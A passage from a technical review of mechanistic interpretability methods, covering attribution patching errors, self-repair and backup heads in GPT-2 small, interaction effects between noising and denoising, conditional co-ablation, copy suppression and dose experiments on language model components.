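*AtP* addresses this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it removed most of the misses among attention components.

The second cause is cancellation. A component can raise the output directly and lower it indirectly through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. A 5% error in the indirect effect can reduce the estimate to about zero, and the component then drops out of the ranking.

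To catch such components, the researchers block the gradient through one layer at a time, compute the scores again, and average their absolute values. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00. With 12 layers, the average (which divides by 11 to make up for blocking the component's own layer) is about 0.09. This average keeps the component on the list for an exact check, but it no longer estimates the effect and has no sign. The method takes one more backward pass per layer.

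There is less evidence for cancellation than for saturation. Three neurons improved most when the researchers blocked layers. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as one would expect if most of it cancels, but the third had no direct effect.

### A reliability score and a second-order correction

Zhang and Wang also use their second-order correction term to warn that an estimate may be wrong. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate:

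R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇f · δ|

If R is 0.1, the first omitted term would change the estimate by 10%. If R is near 1, that term could roughly double the estimate or cancel it. If the remaining terms together are at most a fraction α of the first omitted term, and α is below 1, the error relative to the estimate is between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R.

In the attention example, the second-order term is −0.044, three times the first-order estimate, so R clearly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. The correction helps little, giving −0.059 when the actual effect is −0.498. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.488. In a completely flat region, both R and the correction fail.

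Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could detect estimates that were off by more than 50%, using 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of these estimates, but it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of those flagged were off by that much. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates had such errors, compared with about 3% of those below the threshold. A low score is therefore good evidence that an estimate is roughly right, but a high score mostly means that the estimate needs checking.

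Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small shows what can go wrong. On 50 sentences from the names task, its exact effect averaged 0.765, the 7th largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so nearly half the effect was still missing. The reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. (Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, though the published circuit has it as a previous-token head. They also swap the labels of 9.9, a name mover, and 10.7, a negative name mover. Neither slip affects the ranks.)

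The three kinds of agreement come apart clearly in these data:

| Scores compared with exact effects | True top 20 found | Rank correlation | Size error, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhawan, built for zero ablation | 49% | 0.13 (Spearman) | – |
| Dhawan, built for mean replacement | 66% | 0.87 (Spearman) | – |
| Zhang and Wang, attribution patching | 95% | 0.57 (Kendall) | 18% |
| Zhang and Wang, second-order correction | 100% | 0.57 (Kendall) | 12% |

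The size error is the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of effects. A Kendall correlation of 0.57 means that about 78% of pairs are in the right order. The correction made the sizes more accurate and identified all of the top 20, but it did not improve the overall order. The percentages in the first column are not comparable between the two studies, because a random ranking would identify 14% of the top 20 among 144 heads and 3% among 604 connections.

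With five steps, the size error on the names task fell to 3% in GPT-2 small. Other results were much worse. On the same task in Pythia-410M, one step of correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large for two terms of the series to approximate well. With five steps, the error was still 18%. On factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, the error fell from 52% to 41%.

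Something besides curvature seems to be causing the errors in those cases. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients on one head at a time, which should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. In Pythia-410M, the error was 17% with 10 steps and 18% with 35. In Gemma-2-2B, the two methods had errors of 40.57% and 40.66%. Since two different approximations gave nearly the same wrong answer, the most likely explanation is that the exact runs measured a slightly different quantity, perhaps because of a mismatch in the code. This is a guess from the published figures, but until someone checks it, the large errors are weak evidence about attribution patching itself.

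Zhang and Wang argue that fixes like those in *AtP* cannot work well because most of the error comes from the network's downstream response, not from the component's own nonlinearity. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature of a neuron, with almost no correlation between the two. In their comparison on heads in Pythia-410M, the *AtP* fixes lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the second-order correction lowered it to 1.0%. But they had to write their own version of *AtP*, and their description of the cancellation fix does not match the original. They say the fix suppresses gradients where an activation changes region and requires a single pass. The comparison may therefore not have tested the published method, though the argument about downstream curvature does not depend on it.

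Averaging over prompts does not remove these errors either. Zhang and colleagues found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error, and that a component's error tended to have the same sign across prompts. They therefore used exact measurements on a few prompts to find each head's average error, and corrected the average estimates for new prompts by that amount. On factual completion in two Qwen models, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%. Such a correction helps if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the true average error. For example, if attribution patching overestimates a head's effect by 0.03 on average, subtracting any amount less than 0.06 makes the average estimate more accurate.

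### Scores from a single forward pass

Some scores that take little compute don't use gradients. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) score a component by how strongly its output influences what later components select. For a later attention head, they take the part of its attention scores that comes from the component and measure how much it varies across positions, since adding the same amount at every position changes nothing. For a later MLP block, they measure the size of the component's contribution to the inputs of the block's neurons. The component's score is the sum over all later heads or all later MLP blocks.

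"Attributing Neural Network Predictions to Internal Components by Regression and Ablation" checks its scores against 156 ablations in Pythia-6.9B. Each ablation subtracts one component's output from the input to either the later attention layers or the later MLP blocks. The damage is the resulting rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Within a layer, the Spearman correlation between score and damage averaged 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLP blocks. In four smaller Pythia models, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

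This is good evidence that the scores order components by importance, but the test was easier than the one in the fly model. Chen and colleagues knocked out only five components per layer and chose them to cover the whole range of scores, so their scores differed widely. With five components, a correlation of 0.9 means one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order. The scores are never negative, and they predict how much knocking out a component harms the model's performance on text in general, not the effect on one prediction.

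The same work includes a procedure that traces credit for a single prediction back through the network, but Chen and colleagues warn that contribution is not the same as causal effect. They compared two heads that feed the heads suppressing the repeated name, using sentences from the names task and control sentences in which no name repeats. Head 3.0, which detects repeated names, supplied 4.4% of the credit in the task and 0.2% in the controls. Head 0.1 supplied 10.8% in the task and 14.7% in the controls. Many other heads in the first layer also received high credit whether or not there was a task to perform, much like a constant that the network always adds. Zero ablation could rank such a head near the top, while patching between the two kinds of sentence could give it a score near zero.

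### Strong connections that do not form a circuit

Dhawan also tested whether the connections with the largest effects could produce the fly model's behaviour by themselves. Dhawan kept a chosen set of connections, zeroed the rest, and counted how many of eight movies still gave roughly the same output. A movie counted if the output direction was within 45° of the full model's, the magnitude was within a factor of two, and there was no runaway activity.

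When connections were added in order of their exact effects, the median number needed to pass on six movies was 320 of the 604. When they were added in the order given by attribution patching, the median was all 604. Dhawan also tried a greedy search that added whichever connection helped most at each step, but it did not pass on six movies with 60 or fewer connections in any of the ten models. Knowing the exact single effects was therefore not enough to find a small working set. Those effects apply when a connection's partners and backups are all present, and most of those are gone when only a few dozen connections remain.

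The greedy search seemed to do far better with averages from the test movie in place of zeros, passing in 16 of 20 cases with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the model's light-sensitive cells to its output. The chosen connections in the other 13 could not have carried the image, so the information about the movie must have come from the replacement currents.

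## Experiments that ablate components together

A single-ablation effect is measured with every other component still working. Researchers have known since 2022 that removing three attention heads together can have a much smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects, because other heads make up for the loss. In 2026, two groups measured how poorly single-ablation scores predict the effect of removing several components at once.

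### Name movers, backups and self-repair

The best-known case comes from the names task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) together to check that they had not missed any copies. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then measured each remaining head's direct effect on the logits, which excludes any effect that passes through other heads. Several heads that had contributed little before the ablation were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues picked out eight and called them backup name mover heads. Four of the eight attend to the correct name and copy it, as name movers do. Two copy both names equally, and the other two mostly follow the repeated name. The negative name mover heads lowered the correct name's logit less than before, and head 10.7 began to raise it.

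The MLP blocks showed a similar pattern. GPT-2 small still did well at the task with any single block except the first ablated, but it could not do the task at all with the whole group ablated.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that encourages robustness by randomly switching off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* describes the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters that was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. The experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, the researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. In most layers, the total damage was smaller than the layer's direct effect, although the researchers had expected it to be at least as large because the replacement would also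 impair later layers. A later attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the logit of the most likely token, reduced it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for this self-repair in single heads and on ordinary text. Their measure is

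self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families had positive self-repair on average, though it rarely restored the whole effect. It also varied widely between tokens, from almost none to enough that the correct logit rose after the ablation. No fixed correction factor could therefore convert a head's single-ablation effect into the effect it would have without self-repair.

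Some self-repair needs no backup component at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no later head or MLP block responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

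If the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Rescaling should matter less for a logit difference, which is a smaller number. With a logit difference of 3.56 instead of a logit of 15, the change would be −0.44.

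### Noising as a pure effect plus an interaction

Self-repair is one way a component's effect can depend on the rest of the network. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (June 2026) gave a general account of this dependence for activation patching. They start from the fact that a transformer always has a route around the patched component. The residual stream carries the output of earlier layers past that component, and other heads in the same layer add their own outputs. They call all of this the bypass.

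With a clean and a corrupted prompt, the component and its bypass can each be in a clean or a corrupted state, which makes four possible runs. Noising compares the two runs with a clean bypass, and denoising compares the two with a corrupted bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, a term from the statistics of cause and effect. The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, so

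noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

The interaction comes from nonlinearity in the later layers, as a small example shows. Suppose a component adds 1 to the stream on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the bypass adds 2 and 0, and the later layers square the total. The clean output is 3² = 9. Corrupting the component alone gives 2² = 4, so the noising effect is 5. Restoring the component alone raises the output from 0 to 1² = 1, so the pure effect is 1 and the interaction is 5 − 1 = 4. If the later layers multiplied the total by 3 instead, both effects would be 3 and the interaction would be zero.

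The general formula is

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four runs. The second-order correction to attribution patching has the same form, but with the component's own change on both sides. The formula has two consequences. If the later layers are affine in that region, meaning linear apart from a constant, H̄ is zero and so is the interaction. Otherwise the interaction tends to grow with the distance between the prompts. In the squaring example, halving both changes by bringing the corrupted values up to 0.5 and 1 reduces the interaction from 4 to 1.

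Noising and denoising each measure the component's effect in one particular setting, so calling the denoising effect "pure" does not make it the component's true effect. One could equally write the denoising effect as the noising effect minus the interaction. The decomposition can be used to check whether the setting matters, but this requires running both kinds of patching.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of several models by each effect and correlated the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the names task in the same model, changing only the corrupted prompt lowered the correlation from 0.919, when the prompt swapped the two names, to 0.509, when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On a task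 about comparing years, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

Such correlations can exaggerate the problem, because most heads do almost nothing and their order matters little. But the disagreement also affects the most important heads. These are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt:

| Head | Role in the circuit | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
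|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.113 | 0.481 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | 1.214 | −0.021 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Signals where the repeated name first occurred | 1.082 | 0.020 | 1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | 0.365 |

Denoising ranks the three name movers as the top three of 144 heads. Noising ranks head 9.9 twelfth and head 9.6 third from the bottom, with a negative score. Since 9.6 directly raises the correct name's logit, the most likely explanation is that later components more than make up for its loss.

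Heads 8.6 and 5.5, which help the name movers find the correct name, have the opposite problem. Restoring either head in the corrupted sentence can steer the name movers, but they have no "Mary" to copy because that sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John".

Researchers sometimes evaluate circuit-finding methods on small transformers that they compile from a program instead of training. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction between components in 99 of 129 such programs. Tests on compiled networks could therefore easily miss these interactions, and a method that finds every component of a compiled network may still fail on a trained one.

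### Interactions within a set

When several components are ablated, they also interact. There is one interaction term for every subset of two or more components, so three components have three pair interactions and one interaction among all three. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect equals the sum of the single noising effects and all these terms. The circuit for the names task has 26 heads, which makes about 67 million terms, and single ablations measure none of them.

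The year-comparison task is a simple case with two components. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and GPT-2 small should prefer endings above 32. The output function is the average logit of the endings above 32 minus the average logit of the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of MLP 1 and MLP 2, the second and third MLP blocks (numbering starts at 0), with their averages over prompts in which the first year ended in 01.

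- Ablating MLP 1 alone lowers the output by 0.374.
- Ablating MLP 2 alone lowers it by 0.517.
- Adding these effects predicts a joint effect of 0.891.
- Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, so the interaction is 0.216.

Ablating MLP 1 has an effect of 0.590 once MLP 2 is gone, compared with 0.374 when MLP 2 is intact. Their functions seem to overlap, so ablating only one of them understates its importance. MLP 0 and MLP 1 have an interaction of −0.286, meaning that ablating MLP 1 has a smaller effect once MLP 0 is gone. This is what one would expect if MLP 1 uses the output of MLP 0, because ablating MLP 0 would already disrupt some of what MLP 1 does.

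The two kinds of interaction have opposite signs for the same relationship. When two components can replace each other, the interaction within the pair is positive because losing both is worse than the sum of the effects of losing each one. But noising either component understates what it can do alone, so its interaction with its bypass is negative.

The interaction between two large groups of components can be larger than the effect of one of the groups. On the names task, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so the interaction was −2.52, allowing for rounding. The other heads help when the circuit is intact, but they push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated, and removing them then raises the logit difference by 1.08.

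### Conditional co-ablation

Studying only the intact network cannot reveal a backup that does nothing there. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* with a construction much like a redundant pair. One component passes on the answer only when the main path is missing, and another never affects the output. While the main path works, the two can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect of zero. Any score computed from only those three quantities is then the same for both components.

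Their experiments, from July 2026, show how much single ablation misses on the names task. They set head outputs to zero and measured the fall in the logit difference, which was 2.57 in the intact model on their prompts:

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group, the name movers or the backups, seems important by itself. Removing either group does slightly less harm than the sum of its components' individual effects suggests, but removing both has almost twice the predicted effect of 0.67. A researcher who tested the two groups only separately would have concluded that the effects were roughly additive.

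Gong and colleagues say that the effects of ablating an equally large random set of heads are approximately additive, but they give no figures. The effects probably add up because few heads matter to this task. Eleven heads drawn at random from 144 would include, on average, fewer than one of the eleven in the table, so two heads that can replace each other would rarely both be in the set. Most single effects and most interactions would be close to zero.

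This doesn't mean that random ablations are additive in general. Eleven heads form 55 pairs, while the 1,136 filters that Shah and colleagues removed from a ResNet-50 in each trial form about 645,000. With that many pairs, even very weak interactions can add up to a large effect, and single-ablation effects predicted those trials poorly.

Conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, looks for backups to a set S of components that the researcher already knows about. In this case S is the three name movers, which leaves 141 candidate heads. The method has four steps:

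1. Ablate each candidate in the intact network and record the change in the logits.
2. Ablate all of S together and record the new logits as a second baseline.
3. Ablate S together with each candidate and record the change from the second baseline.
4. Score the candidate by the size of its effect without S minus the size of its effect with S present.

The size of an effect is the average over prompts of

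the sum over tokens of pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no predictions, and it has a size of zero here. Because the formula squares the changes, a positive CoAx score means that the candidate's effect has grown but does not show whether the candidate helps or harms the answer.

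The subtraction in step 4 is the important part because many heads have large effects whether or not the name movers are present, and they would crowd the top of a ranking based on step 3 alone. The change in a candidate's logit effect also measures the sum of all interactions between the candidate and S, without computing each one separately. With three heads in S, there are seven such terms: three pairs, three groups of three and one group of four. The method takes 2 × 141 + 1 = 283 forward passes per prompt, excluding the run on the intact model.

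To test the method, Gong and colleagues checked how highly it ranked the eight known backups. The AUROC was 0.603 for single-ablation effects and 0.665 for the best score from the intact network. Effects measured only after removing the name movers reached 0.758, and CoAx reached 0.941. Four of the eight backups were in its top eight, and about six were in its top 20. The method also works with gradient estimates in place of exact ablations. Taking the same difference between two sets of estimates gave an AUROC of 0.911 with the simplest estimate and 0.938 with a better one.

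This test somewhat favours CoAx, because Wang and colleagues defined the backups by their behaviour after the same three heads were removed. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set using only the intact network. They chose five heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little directly. CoAx found these heads even more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.983, while single ablation scored 0.444, slightly worse than chance.

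Two controls make the result more convincing. In the first, Gong and colleagues left the name movers in place and removed each of 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The AUROC for the known backups fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not only on how much the network is disturbed. In the second, they removed the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs so they couldn't respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held a random set instead, although the random result varied a lot between runs.

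The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across four kinds of circuit heads in GPT-2 small, the correlation between a candidate's CoAx score and how much repair it carried averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, CoAx picked more damaging sets of ten heads than random selection, but a gradient method that uses only the intact network did about as well on average.

The 2026 results also complicate the original account of the backups. Removing the name movers raised the direct contribution of the eight backups by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of all the other heads by slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the noising effect of head 10.7, a negative name mover, changed from −1.25 to 0.27, a larger change than in any of the backups. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect as before. A large part of the compensation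 therefore seems to come from heads that stop opposing the answer, rather than from spare name movers that start to supply it.

### Reading a score near zero

If ablating or noising a single component has almost no effect, the network can do without that component while everything else is working. The component may still be able to do the job alone, as head 9.9 nearly can, or it may become important after another component fails. The methods below reduce this uncertainty, but each misses some cases.

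#### Denoising

Denoising avoids the problem with the name movers because their usual replacements stay corrupted. However, a component can matter and still have a denoising effect near zero, because restoring it alone achieves little if it depends on other components that are still corrupted. Head 5.5, for example, scores 0.020 by denoising and 1.082 by noising.

Running both noising and denoising is better than choosing one, but a dormant backup head can score near zero on both. Noising it has no effect because the name movers are still working. Denoising it restores its activation from the clean run, where it was dormant, so the restored activation contributes nothing useful.

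Using more similar prompts reduces the interaction, but it can do so by hiding the components of interest. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the noising and denoising rankings nearly agree. But both prompts then contain a repeated name, and head 5.5 falls out of the top 26 in the noising ranking, where it places second when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names.

#### Regression

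A regression coefficient averages a component's effect over many states of the network, including some in which the components that can replace it are also ablated. If MLP 1 and MLP 2 were the only components that varied, the coefficient of MLP 1 would be 0.374 + 0.216a, where a is the ablation fraction, or 0.396 at 10% and 0.482 at 50%. A coefficient near zero therefore means that the average effect is small at the chosen fraction.

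Rare states hardly affect that average. At an ablation fraction of 5%, all three name movers are almost never off together. At 75%, they are all off in 42% of trials, but then most of the heads that the backups depend on are off too. For example, Wang and colleagues identified four heads, including 8.6, that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. At ablation fraction a, the probability that the three name movers are off and these four heads are on is a³(1 − a)⁴, which never exceeds 0.84%. A backup that works only in this state would therefore get a small coefficient at any fraction, and a researcher interested in the state has to create it deliberately.

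#### Searching subsets

Testing every combination would resolve this, but it is rarely possible. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, a manageable number, but testing pairs would not reveal a backup head that responds only when all three name movers are missing. Finding that head without prior knowledge requires testing groups of four (the three name movers and the backup), of which there are about 17 million.

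Testing only some of the subsets can make a circuit look more complete than it is. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit's completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the logit differences. The results were similar for ten random subsets and for each class of heads. A greedy search then found subsets for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those subsets mixed heads from several classes, so grouping heads by role had not revealed them.

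#### Removing a known set first

CoAx fixes the three heads whose removal is being studied, which leaves 141 groups of four to test instead of 17 million. A score near zero means that the size of the candidate's effect hardly depends on whether those three heads are present. The candidate could still be a backup for something else, or it could be important with or without those three.

The method also needs a good choice of heads to remove, and ablating heads one at a time may not identify them. In the table of noising effects, single ablation would have missed head 9.6. Denoising put all three name movers at the top, so a sensible procedure would be to find the main heads by denoising and then look for their backups by co-ablation, though neither study tested this combination. The starting set need not be complete, since CoAx also reached an AUROC of 0.94 when Gong and colleagues removed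 only one of the name movers. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out name movers. With all three name movers in the set, adding one unrelated head lowered the AUROC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

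## What positive and negative scores show

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small has a negative noising score on the names task. There are several possible explanations for a score like this:

- Opposition: the head works against the correct answer on this input.
- Another function: the head does something that helps on most text but has a cost here.
- Compensation: the head offsets a component that pushes an answer too hard, so its score depends on what that component is doing.
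- Noise: the sign comes from the estimate, for example because there were too few trials, the gradient approximation was poor or the zero point was misplaced.

Saying that a head opposes the answer on a single input does little more than restate its negative score. The other explanations can be tested. If the head has another function, it should help on other text. If it is compensating, it should oppose the answer less when what it compensates for is weaker. If the sign is due to noise, it should often change when a researcher repeats the measurement on new data.

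### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love", a word that has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression, and it has three steps:

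1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence.
3. The head lowers that token's logit.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the text. The head suppresses it as it would suppress "love", but here "Mary" is the right answer.

McDougall and colleagues sampled completions from the 5% where the head most reduced GPT-2 small's loss, and 80% of the sample showed all three steps. That top 5% accounts for half of the head's total benefit, but the sample provides little evidence about completions where the head helped less. They also checked the weights using simplified inputs. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other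 token.

Their broadest test deletes everything the head writes directly to the output except copy suppression. They keep only its negative effect on the tokens it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts at that point. Then

effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole direct effect ablated)

where D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, a measure of how much the predictions change. The result was 76.9%. This is strong evidence about the head's main function, although McDougall and colleagues do not explain when the head suppresses a token strongly and when it hardly does so.

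Two of the explanations therefore apply to the same head. It has another function, because copy suppression lowers GPT-2 small's loss on ordinary text, so ablating the head does harm by that measure. It also compensates when the name movers are ablated. Both negative name mover heads attend more to a name when the name movers copy it, so they oppose the answer less once the name movers are gone. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 39% of the self-repair on the names task. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 also changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident on ordinary text, but McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect and not the reason such heads form in training.

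A method that keeps only components with positive scores will leave this head out. Suppose the name movers add 5 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 1.5, for a total of 3.5. A circuit with only the positive components gives 5. This circuit still picks the right name, so an accuracy test would not reveal the omission, but it is more confident than the full model. It also makes the name movers look more necessary than they are, because it lacks the negative heads, which subtract less when the name movers are removed.

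### Writers and cancellers

Some negative heads do not seem to be compensating for anything. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt had four pairs of numbers labeled A or B, then a fifth pair for the model to label. A hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is greater than 7", determined the labels. Wang tested three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on two families of rules, "hierarchical" ones that mostly compare numbers and "modular" ones about divisibility.

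To assign signs, Wang paired prompts that had the same final pair of numbers but examples from different rules. The output R is the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. For each pair of prompts, Wang compared R on the clean prompt, R on the prompt with the changed rule, and R after an intervention on one head's direct path to the output. The head's score is

d = average of (R after intervention − R corrupted) / (R clean − R corrupted)

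A score of 0.1 means the head alone moves the output a tenth of the way back to its clean value. A negative score means the head moves the output further away. Among the heads that passed a significance test, Wang called those with scores of at least 0.05 writers and those with scores of −0.05 or less cancellers. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, this gave 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified in both families.

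Wang then zeroed each group on 500 new prompts per combination. These are the average changes in R:

| Model and rules | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, hierarchical | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1B, hierarchical | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| 1.4B, hierarchical | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| 410M, modular | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| 1B, modular | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
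| 1.4B, modular | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

The signs assigned to single heads correctly predicted the direction of every group effect. In the first row, someone who removed all 14 heads at once would have concluded that none of them mattered.

The table also shows that removing the cancellers raises R by 0.11 to 0.25 after the writers are gone (the difference between the last column and the first), about as much as when the writers are present. This is evidence against one form of compensation, in which the cancellers only offset the writers, because removing them should then do nothing once the writers are gone.

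Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but this is weaker evidence than the changes in R. The intact models were right only 55% to 61% of the time. If the prompts used all rules and number pairs equally often, always giving the more common label would be right 61% of the time for the hierarchical rules and 71% for the modular ones. No intact model did better than that, so an ablation could raise accuracy just by pushing the model towards the more common label. The changes in R stayed positive even when Wang replaced the cancellers with their average outputs, which preserves any constant preference for one label.

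At least some of these heads more likely serve another function. When Wang tested the 410M model on antonyms, removing the hierarchical cancellers lowered the correct word's logit by 1.56, so they help on that task. Head 11.4, a canceller for both rule families, also helped slightly with antonyms and had almost no effect on questions about capital cities. A canceller is therefore a head with a negative effect on a particular task, and the label may not apply on another.

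### Dose experiments

If a component is compensating for a signal, its opposition should shrink as that signal weakens. An ordinary ablation tests only one strength of the signal. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu varied the strength in steps.

They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner with the same wording except for one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The dose λ sets a core neuron's activation:

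activation = m + λ(a − a′)/2

where a is its activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner, and m is the midpoint between them. If a is 6 and a′ is 2, a dose of 1 leaves the activation at 6, a dose of 0 sets it to 4, which favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, as if the partner had been the input. Zero ablation would be a dose of −2 here. It would not just remove the signal but push it well past its value for the opposite answer.

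At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of units in later layers. They replaced a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the same dose, and recorded how much the margin for the correct verdict fell. A positive E means that the unit supports the verdict. They then fitted a straight line:

E = own + γλ

The term "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ measures how the contribution changes with the core's signal. A unit with a negative γ opposes the signal and is called a counterweight, while a unit with a positive γ passes the signal on and is called a relay. Of the 81 units that could receive the core's signal, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for the whole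 network, because the units were chosen for having weights that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B is a counterweight. Its contribution, summed over true and false statements, was −2.1 in the intact model, +1.1 at a dose of −1, and +3.9 at −7, the most extreme dose. A negative score for this neuron is correct in the intact model but wrong once the core's signal is reversed. This is similar to the sign reversal between components D and E in the formal analysis.

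Removing the signal reduces the stronger counterweights' opposition to the verdict but doesn't turn it into support. On the fitted line, this neuron's contribution crosses zero at a dose of about −0.3, when the core already leans towards the wrong answer. The main examples from the other three models also cross zero at negative doses. However, several much weaker units in Llama-3-8B start to support the verdict before the dose reaches 0.

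To test the lines, Ahmad and colleagues fitted them at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The R² on these new doses ranged from 0.65 for Mistral-7B to 0.91 for Llama-3-8B. This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but the claim of a straight-line law has limits:

- The count of 68 comes from a test of whether the slope is zero, not of whether the response is straight.
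- The new doses lie between the fitted ones. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted them with about a quarter of the squared error, so the responses do have some curvature.
- Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the line no longer fits.
- The main experiments cover one task and one answer token.

They also ran the experiment on the names task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven followed a line, all of them counterweights. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. This result agrees with the copy-suppression account, though it comes from a different kind of intervention.

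The weights alone give some idea of how strong a coupling is. In the four larger models, the alignment between what the core writes and what a unit reads had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ. But the alignment measure has no sign, so telling a counterweight from a relay still requires an intervention.

### When the sign is noise

A score averaged over inputs can change sign from one sample of inputs to the next.

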